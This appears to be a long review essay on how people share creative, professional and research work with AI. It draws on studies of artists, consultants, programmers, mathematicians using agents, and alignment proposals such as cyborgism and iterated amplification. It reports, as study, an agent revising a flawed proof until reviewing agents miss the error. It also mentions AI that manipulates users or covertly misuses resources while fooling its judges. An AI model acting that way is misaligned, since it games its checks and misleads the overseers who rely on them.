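Software can take over some of this work. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) describes a loop in which one model writes the prompt, another renders the picture and a third criticises it so the prompt can be revised. More rounds helped, mainly by correcting which objects appeared, where they were and how they related to each other, but the benefit soon levelled off. Such a loop corrects departures from a request, but it can't work out that the illustrator would rather have an empty kitchen, which is the kind of change people often make after seeing a few drafts.

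Experience seems to matter even when the model does all the drawing. *A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI* reports experiments in which raters found pictures most creative when professional artists had written the prompts, less so when an AI had, and least when novices had. The Computer Vision Center's *Human creativity still surpasses “creative” generative AI, according to recent research* (2026) describes a study which found that artists and ordinary people both did better than image models at tasks of creative imagination, and that the models did especially badly without human guidance. The researchers tested only Stable Diffusion, a freely available image model, not the newer systems that handle both text and images, as The Brighter Side of News noted in *AI struggles with true creativity compared to humans, study finds*.

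### What happened when artists adopted the models

The main evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024), a study of more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of a large art-sharing website. Zhou and Lee identified about 5,800 of these users as AI adopters from tags such as "Midjourney" (a commercial image program) and posts in AI art communities, and dated each artist's adoption from the first such post.

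To estimate the effect of adoption, they compared how adopters changed with how non-adopters changed over the same period:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before).

If adopters went from 15 works a month to 22 while the others went from 15 to 16, the estimated effect would be 6 works a month. This estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The assumption could fail if artists who are newly enthusiastic about making art both post more and try a new tool. Zhou and Lee ran several tests for this problem and also built comparison groups that matched the adopters' earlier history more closely. The results held, though they are weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned the tool at random would provide.

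*Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, a Boston University study, found that people who adopted generative AI posted about 7 extra works in the month they started, an increase of 50%, and about 15 extra in the next month. The increase later settled at about 25%.

Zhou and Lee measured the value of a work by how many favourites it received per view in its first two weeks. This rate did not clearly change for the first three months, but by the sixth month it had risen from 2% to 3%. Artists may have needed time to learn the tools, but the tools were also improving. Favourites also reflect popularity, so some of the rise could come from artists posting in communities whose members already like AI art.

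Comparing artists with and without a model tests augmentation. It can't show complementarity, because nobody posted pictures the model made without guidance. The better average result for creation tasks in the 2024 meta-analysis doesn't establish complementarity either.

### More pictures, less variety

Zhou and Lee measured novelty in two ways. For content, software wrote a caption for each picture and turned the caption into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For visual style, a neural network did the same with the picture itself. The distance between two works with lists u and v is

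1 − (u·v) / (|u||v|),

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A work is novel if it is far from the works that came before it.

| Adopters compared with non-adopters | Average novelty | Peak novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Fell | Rose, but only marginally significant |
| Visual style | Fell | Fell |

The typical picture became more ordinary in both subject and style, while the most unusual subjects became a little more unusual. This rise in peak novelty is weak evidence of new ideas, partly because it was only marginally significant. The method also records a work's average, smallest and largest distance from earlier works. If the peak is based on the largest distance, it might only mean that a picture is very unlike one earlier work on the site, rather than unlike all of them.

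Artists whose content became more novel after they adopted AI tended to get more favourites per view, however original their subjects had been before. The gain was largest for those whose earlier work had been the most visually unusual. But a more unusual visual style often went with fewer favourites. Zhou and Lee conclude that having ideas and filtering the results may become more important than manual skill. These findings are correlational, and Zhou and Lee acknowledge that the part about filtering is partly speculation, because they saw only the pictures that artists chose to publish.

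Favourites were also spread slightly more evenly among adopters. Their Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same share) to 1 (one person has everything), was 0.794, compared with 0.807 for artists who never adopted and 0.824 for artists who had not adopted yet. The difference from artists who never adopted could be chance (p = 0.067), while the difference from those who had not adopted yet is clearer but still small.

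Making more pictures could by itself explain why new ideas appear while the average picture gets duller. If an artist makes 100 pictures a year and 2% contain a really new idea, she has 2 new ideas a year. If she makes 150 with a model and the share drops to 1.6%, she has 2.4, although each picture is less likely to contain one.

In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) studied 31,076 artists between August 2021 and December 2023. They treated each picture's subject as a point in space and drew the tightest boundary around all the points, like a rubber band around pins. They counted a picture at a corner of the boundary as a new idea. After the release of Midjourney, AI users had on average 2.2% more such pictures than similar non-users. When they recalculated the figure as if both groups had produced the same number of works, AI users had 2.1%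 fewer.

They also looked for a "human-AI effect", in which the person and the model together reach ideas that extra output alone would not explain. They found no evidence of one, but their measure could easily miss it. It counts only extremes, so it would not count a good combination of familiar things, such as Picasso's use of African art. It also does not measure the quality of ideas.

The gains spread beyond a few top artists. The most prolific tenth of AI users made nearly 35% of the corner pictures before the models arrived and about 23% by the end of 2023, while the share for the top tenth of non-users stayed above 30%. Artists who had explored little before gained most, because they increased their output most. Those who had already explored widely barely increased their output, and Zhou and colleagues suggest they kept working as deliberately as before.

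Both studies describe hobbyists using the models of 2022 and 2023. A lead in the number of new ideas appeared only after October 2022, when Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out. Artists could retrain it on their own subjects and control poses and composition, which the closed programs did not allow. Tools that give more control may therefore change the result again.

### What a loop does without a person

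Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had two models make pictures in a loop with no person involved. One model drew a picture from a prompt, the second described the picture, the first drew a new picture from the description, and so on for 100 rounds. They used 100 prompts chosen to be as different as possible and ran each at seven levels of randomness in the descriptions, for a total of 700 runs.

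One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents. The picture turned into people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the endings into 12 groups and called them "visual elevator music". More randomness made the pictures change more from round to round, but the runs still ended with the same kinds of picture. Using other models didn't prevent this either.

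Probably each description keeps what is easy to name, and the next picture replaces the rest with whatever is most typical. Hintze and colleagues point out that when people pass on a story from memory, each teller similarly shifts it towards what they expect.

The number 12 is rough. The sorting method forms groups whether or not they are sharply separate, and it found about 15 to 20 when applied to one level of randomness at a time. One of the 12 groups includes subjects ranging from landscapes to animals that share dramatic lighting. The loop also didn't reward originality, so the experiment shows where these models drift when left alone, not how creative they can be.

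An illustrator can interrupt the drift toward generic pictures by rejecting a fourth stormy lighthouse, but the experiment did not test this because no version of it included a person. The artists in Zhou and Lee's study who adopted AI chose their own pictures, and their work still became more alike. People may choose generic pictures because they or their audience like them.

Asking several models may not restore much variety. A Duke University team gave three creativity tests to 22 language models and more than 100 people. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people, heise online reports in *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*. A reader can find one chatbot's answer original, and the loss of variety shows only when many people's answers are compared.

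### Is a model a good creative partner?

Two recent experiments on written ideas seem to contradict each other. In *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, 208 people thought of unusual uses for objects and wrote short stories, either in 68 pairs of people or in 72 pairs of one person and GPT-4o. The pairs with AI seemed to do better at first, mainly because the model wrote more. Their ideas were no more original or diverse than those of the human pairs, and people's own contributions were less creative when they worked with the model. Human partners also became more effective over time.

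Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, compared teams of three or six people with teams of three or six copies of a language model. The teams tackled six problems, including plastic waste, staff turnover and a made-up pandemic in which people can't stop saying sorry. Five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from, and the creativity score was

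creativity = novelty × usefulness.

The model teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference came from novelty, where the model teams scored 0.532 and the human teams 0.309. Their usefulness scores were about the same. The best model idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48.

| | *Creative or Uncreative Partner* | Hu and colleagues |
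|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two people, or a person and a model | Teams of people, or teams of models |
| Task | Unusual uses and stories | Solutions to six problems |
| Model | GPT-4o | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 |
| Measure | Originality and diversity, allowing for length | Novelty times usefulness |

The two studies differ most in what they compared. Hu and colleagues showed that models can produce highly rated ideas, but they had no mixed teams. The experiment with pairs tested whether a model makes a person more creative, which is a different question, so both results can be true. *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI* (Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive, 2024) found that ChatGPT's ideas were rated highest, followed by those from people using AI and then those from people alone, which is the familiar pattern of augmentation without complementarity.

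The tasks also favour different strengths. A solution to plastic waste can draw on the many facts about biology, economics and engineering that a model has learned, while a new use for a fork requires less knowledge. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes another experiment, in which pairs of people had their clearest lead on the fork, and people with ChatGPT did no better than people with a search engine.

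The newer models may explain part of the gap but not all of it, since even single copies of GPT-4.1 averaged 0.253, well above the human teams. Raters may also have preferred the models' ideas to people's because they were more fully written out. Hu and colleagues checked that length didn't explain why some ways of organising a discussion among models worked better than others, but that check doesn't rule out an effect of length on the comparison with people. Ratings of single ideas also don't measure how much the thousands of model ideas resembled each other.

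None of these experiments involved pictures, so they are at best indirect evidence about art.

### Cyborgism

In 2023, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed a research method called cyborgism that closely resembles making a picture with a model. A person uses a model to generate several continuations of a text, keeps the promising ones, edits them and branches again. The main tool, Loom, shows the text as a tree, so the user can return to any point and try another path.

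Choosing among continuations gives the person a surprising amount of control. If she picks one of eight continuations ten times in a row, she has selected one path out of

8¹⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion

without typing a word. But she can only choose what the model offers. If the continuation she wants has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, a batch of eight will include it less than 1% of the time, and she had better write it herself.

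In this arrangement, the model supplies breadth and unexpected material, while the person sets the goal, notices mistakes and keeps track of the long-term direction, which GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that inspired the method, easily lost. She also learns how the model tends to continue a text, as Nielsen learned the weaknesses of his chess engine. The word "cyborg" has a stricter meaning here than in studies of office work, because the person must be the only one steering, which rules out an agent that pursues a goal on her behalf.

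For this reason the proposal's proponents favour base models, which have learned only to predict text, over models that developers have also trained to be helpful assistants. They argue that the extra training narrows what a model can produce and makes it more goal-directed. They also worry that research on automated assistants, even for safety work, helps people build dangerous agents. If they are right about the narrowing, base models might lose less variety than chatbots, but they offered no experiment to show this.

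The evidence that cyborgism works is mostly anecdotal. The user whose experience shaped it said that GPT-3 had not directly helped much with alignment research, and that they had mainly learned from it how such models behave. Its proponents listed failure to speed up research as the most obvious risk.

Even if it worked, the person could become the bottleneck, as one commenter argued using Amdahl's law. If a model makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

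1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If reading and choosing take up a fifth of the researcher's time, p is 0.8, and even an infinitely fast model can make her at most five times faster. An agent that doesn't wait for her has no such limit. A reply accepted that agents would eventually win but argued for keeping people in the loop for as long as possible.

The proponents considered misuse the weakest point of the plan, since a tool that speeds up safety research would probably also speed up the development of more powerful AI. They suggested not publicising such tools, or keeping them closed, but recognised that the restrictions most likely to work would also limit the benefit. People would also be tempted to record the person's choices and train a model to make them, which would lead to the automation the method was meant to avoid.

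Other objections concern the person. One commenter doubted that anyone knows how to tell whether a person is still in control of the cyborg they have become part of. Another described losing a lot of sleep, as well as the sense of a boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text. The user behind Loom replied that seeing many branches at once makes each one feel arbitrary and so weakens the text's emotional hold, but also said that a good interface should be invisible. An invisible interface is hard to reconcile with staying in control, because a researcher who no longer notices where the model's suggestions begin will struggle to judge them.

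## How do professionals share work with AI?

Professionals who work with AI mostly use it to draft memos, advertisements or computer code, and decide for themselves what to ask for and what to accept. In field experiments, they usually get more done this way and often do better work. They do worse when the AI makes plausible mistakes, and software developers increasingly can't read all the code it writes. Few of these experiments tested the AI by itself, so they mostly measure augmentation and can rarely show complementarity.

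### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The experiment that started much of this research tested GPT-4 in 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic consulting tasks and let some of them use the model. They chose some tasks they thought GPT-4 could do and one they thought it couldn't. They called the boundary between the two a "jagged frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

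According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), consultants with GPT-4 were 23 to 28% faster on tasks within its ability, and their work scored 40% higher for quality. Consultants who had been below average improved by 43%, and the others by 17%. On the task outside its ability, consultants with GPT-4 were also faster and their recommendations seemed better, but they were correct 19 percentage points less often than consultants without it.

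So there wasn't even augmentation on this task. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the consultants "fell asleep at the wheel", an example of over-reliance. The researchers picked the task to make the model fail, so the 19 points don't indicate how often consultants run into such tasks at work. Newer models can also do things that GPT-4 could not, so the boundary has moved.

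A more recent experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), also found that people with AI worked faster and that the quality of their work rose by 18%. But the gain depended on the kind of task. Participants earned more for work with high grades, and AI raised their earnings by $1.58 a minute on ordinary tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks the study classed as agentic, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

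### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

The 2023 experiment suggested that consultants who questioned or amended the model's suggestions did better than those who accepted them passively. *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, a later study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, looked at this more closely by recording how people used the model.

MIT Sloan describes a study in which 244 junior associates and consultants at the Boston Consulting Group had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands should receive investment. They had interview notes and business data, and could use a tool built on GPT-4 as they wished. The researchers scored each participant's memo to the chief executive on whether it picked the right brand and how persuasive it was.

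The researchers sorted the consultants into three groups. Centaurs gave the model particular parts of the task, cyborgs worked with it throughout, and self-automators handed over most of the task and accepted the model's output. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, a summary of the study, reports that 14% were centaurs, 60% were cyborgs and 27% were self-automators.

The researchers report in Fortune (2026) that centaurs picked the right brand most often. They think this is because centaurs kept control of the analysis and judged the model's contributions for themselves. Cyborgs wrote equally persuasive memos but were less accurate, so extensive exchanges with a model don't guarantee that anyone checks its reasoning. Self-automators were the fastest, but the researchers think this way of working hindered their professional development.

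This evidence is too limited to recommend that everyone become a centaur. If 14% of the 244 consultants were centaurs, the result rests on about 34 people. The consultants also chose their own way of working, and someone who is good at analysing brands may both find the right answer and see less reason to ask a model. Researchers would have to assign the styles at random to tell whether the style or the skill explains the result.

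### An AI in place of a colleague

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that compared individuals and pairs, each with and without AI. Harvard D^3, a research group that counts the experiment among its own work, summarises the result by saying that individuals with AI performed as well as a team.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or an AI partner. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report, working in a shared window with a chat panel. The AI partner, built on GPT-4o, had access to the whole workspace and could write a message, edit the text, choose a picture or generate a new one every ten seconds. It could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad.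 Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI.

A separate group of 1,168 people then rated the ads on a seven-point scale.

| | Teams with an AI, compared with pairs of people |
|---|---|
| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Rating of the text | 0.32 points higher |
| Rating of the picture | 0.14 points lower |
| Raters' likelihood of clicking | No clear difference |
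| Messages per person | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |

The 50% gain is per person. Based on the totals, each person made about 3.9 ads in a human pair and about 5.8 with the AI, so a human pair still made more ads in total, roughly 7.7. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down. Because nobody worked alone, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from having an AI partner and how much came from not having to coordinate with a stranger.

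The last two rows of the table show that people with an AI partner wrote less and gave more instructions, and a smaller share of their messages was friendly or emotional. Those whose messages kept to the task produced more and better ads, whereas human pairs produced more when their conversation was friendly. People who delegated more to the AI produced ads with better text, but the ads were more alike, as happened with the work of artists who took up image models. These links between how people worked and what they produced are only correlations, because Ju and Aral assigned the partner but not the way of working with it.

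They then ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. The two kinds of team did about equally well overall. Ju and Aral think the better text and worse pictures cancelled out. The experiment took place in October 2024, and image models have improved since, so the picture result may be out of date.

### Are programmers faster with AI?

Studies of software development have produced the most data and the most confusing results. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three randomised trials, with 4,867 developers in total, in which access to a code-completion assistant raised the number of finished tasks by 26%. Less experienced developers gained more.

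METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result with experienced people. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it recruited 16 developers from established open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

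The slowdown was measured among people who knew their code very well and used tools from early 2025, so it may not hold for others. The same mistaken belief could affect other claims about productivity, because many of them rely on people's own estimates. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement.

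In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both confidence intervals include zero. The researchers consider the data unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

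Some developers refused to take part in METR's study, probably partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25 hours out of 100, or 25%. If she withholds three of the five on which AI helps, the trial covers only seven tasks and shows a saving of 10 hours out of 70, or 14%.

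Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers using several agents at once worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to report how long a task took. Some also said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. Becker and colleagues think AI probably sped these developers up by early 2026, and that their estimate is likely a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%. However, its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI and doesn't offer the number as a best guess.

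Researchers can get around the refusals by letting everyone use AI and varying which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster. Those with Anthropic's newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Since everyone worked on the same task, nobody could hold back tedious tasks. However, this design compares one model with another, so it no longer measures what people gain over working without AI.

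### When review becomes the constraint

Timing single tasks also misses what happens to the work afterwards. In most companies, a developer submits a code change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it is added to the codebase. If AI helps everyone write more code, reviewers have more to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and by the end of the study about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

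Output did double, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month to 44.3, but it took ten months. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared adopters with their colleagues over the same months, much as Zhou and Lee did for artists. They found a jump of about 12% when a developer started using AI and a further gain of about 30% that built up with use, for a total of

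1.12 × 1.30 ≈ 1.46.

This is the main estimate. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The slow build-up could explain why short studies find so little, but productive developers also use AI more, so the gain may not all come from experience with the tools. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer code and by 12% in code from before 2022, though the 12% figure is uncertain. The smaller gain in older code fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers on established projects.

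The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

The company's pull requests, including those from new staff, grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
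|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The change is larger in absolute numbers than in percentages because the volume of pull requests grew. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it later had 310. The number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more than they used to. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

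He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss a fault that appears a year later, or working code that nobody at the company understands. The result also comes from one company in unusually favourable conditions, and He and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound for others.

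More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed records from over 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after the companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which teams completed tasks and major features didn't clearly change. Pull requests took 49% longer on average to be accepted (10.48 days, up from 7.03, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*), and reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes another study, which found that developers with AI write much more code, but the amount of software they release increases far less.

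The companies in Chen and Stratton's study mostly kept people reviewing code, and waited longer for reviews. The company that He and colleagues studied let automated reviewers take over much of the work, and its output rose further. A company with too few reviewers has to either wait longer or give up some human review, unless it writes less code.

AI developers face the same choice with the code behind their own systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared once contributors were weighted appropriately. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell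 below 30%. That group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't account for all of the difference.

### Directing many agents

In the newest arrangement, one person sets a goal and several agents work on it in parallel for hours or days. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Google DeepMind built for mathematicians. All of the paper's claims about the system's usefulness come from the company that built it.

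The mathematician first discusses the problem with a coordinating agent, which asks what she wants to prove and writes down a research question and goals. The coordinator waits for her approval, then starts a separate line of work for each goal, such as searching the literature or writing a program, and passes it to other agents. Reviewing agents must accept each result before the system marks it as finished. She can read drafts and send instructions at any time, or leave the agents alone. If they get stuck, the coordinator asks her for help. Notes in the margin of each draft show where a claim came from and which parts the reviewers disputed.

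The topologist Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem about finite groups. It produced a proof that a reviewing agent rejected as flawed. Lackenby read the proof anyway, found its strategy very clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The agents wrote up the corrected proof, and he generalised it. Neither had a complete proof before his correction, which makes this a good candidate for complementarity. But nobody ran the agents again to see whether they could close the gap without him.

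Lackenby thought the system worked best for users who know the area, and another early user said using it well takes some skill. A third got a useful lemma from it and also valued a failure, because the agents quickly reached a dead end on an idea he might have spent a week on. Zheng and colleagues picked these cases from a small group of users and acknowledge that others found the system less helpful.

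Zheng and colleagues also describe a failure that they say is relatively rare. An agent that can't repair a faulty argument may keep revising it until the reviewing agents no longer detect the fault. The mathematician then receives an argument that the reviewers have approved, with an error that is hard for her to find too.

AI companies also use agents for their own research. OpenAI claimed in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's abilities and risks doesn't mention this.

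In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional money for computing. They couldn't look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

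The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite, but gave no advice on the research. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

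The agent's mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. On the first question, it planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to try three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours because of some early promise. On the second, it dropped its initial ideas after small tests and concluded that no similar idea would work. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

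AI reviewers gave the agents many of the objections that the authors later made, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. But the reviews listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been biased, since they had their own way of answering the questions and knew that AI had written the submissions. Still, their objections were basic enough that bias alone is unlikely to explain the scores. They also liked parts of the submissions, including a few minor findings and initial hypotheses that resembled their own.

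Lackenby saw that a rejected proof was worth saving. The agents in this test also needed someone to judge their work and see that one line of it was not worth continuing. A researcher who checked in after the first day might have told them so. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, so it is unknown how much direction the agents would have needed, or whether giving it would have taken less time than doing the research.

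## What is factored cognition?

Factored cognition is an extreme form of decomposition in which each person or model does one small piece of the thinking and sees little of the rest. Programmers and mathematicians who direct AI agents sometimes can't judge long stretches of the agents' work. They might be able to if the work came in pieces that a person could check in a few minutes. But nobody has shown that hard thinking in general can be divided this way, and there are serious reasons to doubt it.

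### One question, many workers

The non-profit research organisation Ought (2018) described how people could do this. Each worker gets about 15 minutes and a workspace with one question and a scratchpad, and can't see the rest of the system. She can answer the question, write notes or ask subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a different worker, who gets the same kind of workspace and can ask subquestions of her own.

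Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the question of how many US dimes it would take to fill a bathtub. The work might go like this, with invented numbers apart from the size of a dime:

1. The first worker asks for the volume of a dime, the volume of a bathtub, and the share of a container that loose coins fill.
2. One worker looks up the dime and replies 0.34 cubic centimetres.
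3. The worker with the bathtub question asks others for its length, width and depth. They reply 150, 50 and 40 centimetres, and she multiplies these to get 300,000 cubic centimetres.
4. Another worker replies that loose coins fill about 60% of the space.
5. The first worker calculates 300,000 × 0.6 / 0.34, and answers that it would take about 530,000 dimes.

One person could do all this in 15 minutes, but researchers hope the same method will work for questions that would take her months.

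Some questions involve more material than a worker has time to read. To ask why a character in a novel crashed a car, a worker sends the question with a pointer, which works like a link to the book. The next worker opens only the pages she needs and can pass the pointer on. With pointers, the workers could in principle run any computer program by carrying out one step each. Since they could follow any procedure, the system would fail to solve a problem only if they couldn't come up with the right one.

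The time limit and the isolation are deliberate. Someone who works on a problem for a month develops an understanding that she never fully writes down. In Ought's system, everything that passes from one worker to another is recorded, so a model could learn to do the same work. Ought also hoped such a model would be safer, because any bad result would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed, but it called this "far from a guarantee".

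Ought later corrected its account and defined factored cognition more narrowly, as the research question of whether and how people can break complex thinking into small, meaningful pieces. An answer would also be useful for delegating work to other people, but it would not by itself make an AI system safe.

### The size of the tree, and HCH

The questions and subquestions form a tree. If every worker asks b subquestions and this goes on for d levels, the number of workspaces is

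(b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

If each question is split into five subquestions, four levels deep, the result is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, the work takes about 195 hours, or roughly five working weeks. With enough people, and if each person asks all her subquestions at once, the answer could arrive in 75 minutes, because the longest chain has five workers.

Ought limits the number of workspaces with a budget. The first worker might start with 781 workspaces, use one herself and give 156 to each of her five subquestions. The number needed rises steeply with depth, and ten levels instead of four would take about 12 million workspaces, or 3 million hours of work.

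With an unlimited budget, the tree could go on forever. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who was on Ought's board, had earlier described an idealised tree of this kind and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of perfect copies of herself, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano meant it as a precise description of what a person would conclude with unlimited help, which a real system could try to approximate.

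### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to get the answers of a huge tree of subquestions without running the whole tree. A person answers questions with the help of a model, and the model learns to imitate the answers they produce together. The improved model then helps the person give better answers, and the cycle repeats.

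*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person who answers a question with access to a model M. Training repeatedly moves M towards Amp(M), which itself improves as M does. If the person always asks the model five subquestions, the stages look like this:

| Model | What it learns to imitate | Workspaces in the tree it approximates |
|---|---|---|
| M₀ | A person alone | 1 |
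| M₁ | A person with five answers from M₀ | 6 |
| M₂ | A person with five answers from M₁ | 31 |
| M₃ | A person with five answers from M₂ | 156 |
| M₄ | A person with five answers from M₃ | 781 |

Each training example takes one person and five calls to the model, but if the imitation is good, M₄ answers as the whole tree of 781 would. In practice the stages overlap. The model first answers at random, then learns the simple answers the person can give unaided. She uses those to build slightly better answers, which the model then learns.

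Christiano and colleagues wanted a way to train AI on tasks that people can't judge as a whole. Their example is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. People may judge whole designs badly, and finding out which one works better takes about ten years. Developers could instead train the AI to score well on something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but the AI might then learn to manipulate users or keep up false appearances.

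With iterated amplification, copies of the model would estimate the building costs, the likely delays and which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. A person would combine their answers, which requires value judgements such as how much risk the city should accept. The model would learn these judgements along with the facts, and nobody would have to assess more than a few answers at a time. The split only has to make the person with the model's answers somewhat better than the model alone, even if it is inefficient.

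Programs like AlphaZero improve in a similar loop. They use search to find better moves than their network would choose on its own, train the network to choose those moves without the search, and repeat. But a board game has a winner, so the program has an outside check on its progress. Iterated amplification has no such check, so if the person combines the answers badly, the model learns to do the same.

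### Where people drop out

In practice, people do much less of the work than this description suggests. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which subquestions the person would ask and how she would combine the answers, and this model takes her place in producing the training data. She still has to supply new examples throughout training, because the answers she responds to change as the main model improves. Once the main model is good enough, it could also take over some of the work of choosing subquestions and weighing answers.

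The finished model answers a question without splitting it, and its internal computation generally won't resemble the tree. A user therefore can't check its steps as she could check the workspaces. Ought said that developers might need to examine the model's internals to verify that it behaves as it was trained to.

How much this matters depends on how exact the imitation is. MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a critique of Christiano's approach by its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky liked the idea of imitation, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. But he argued that if an imitation only fools a human judge, it could differ from the original in any way the judge can't detect. For example, a program could solve a Rubik's Cube as requested while also using the computer's memory to send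 phone signals.

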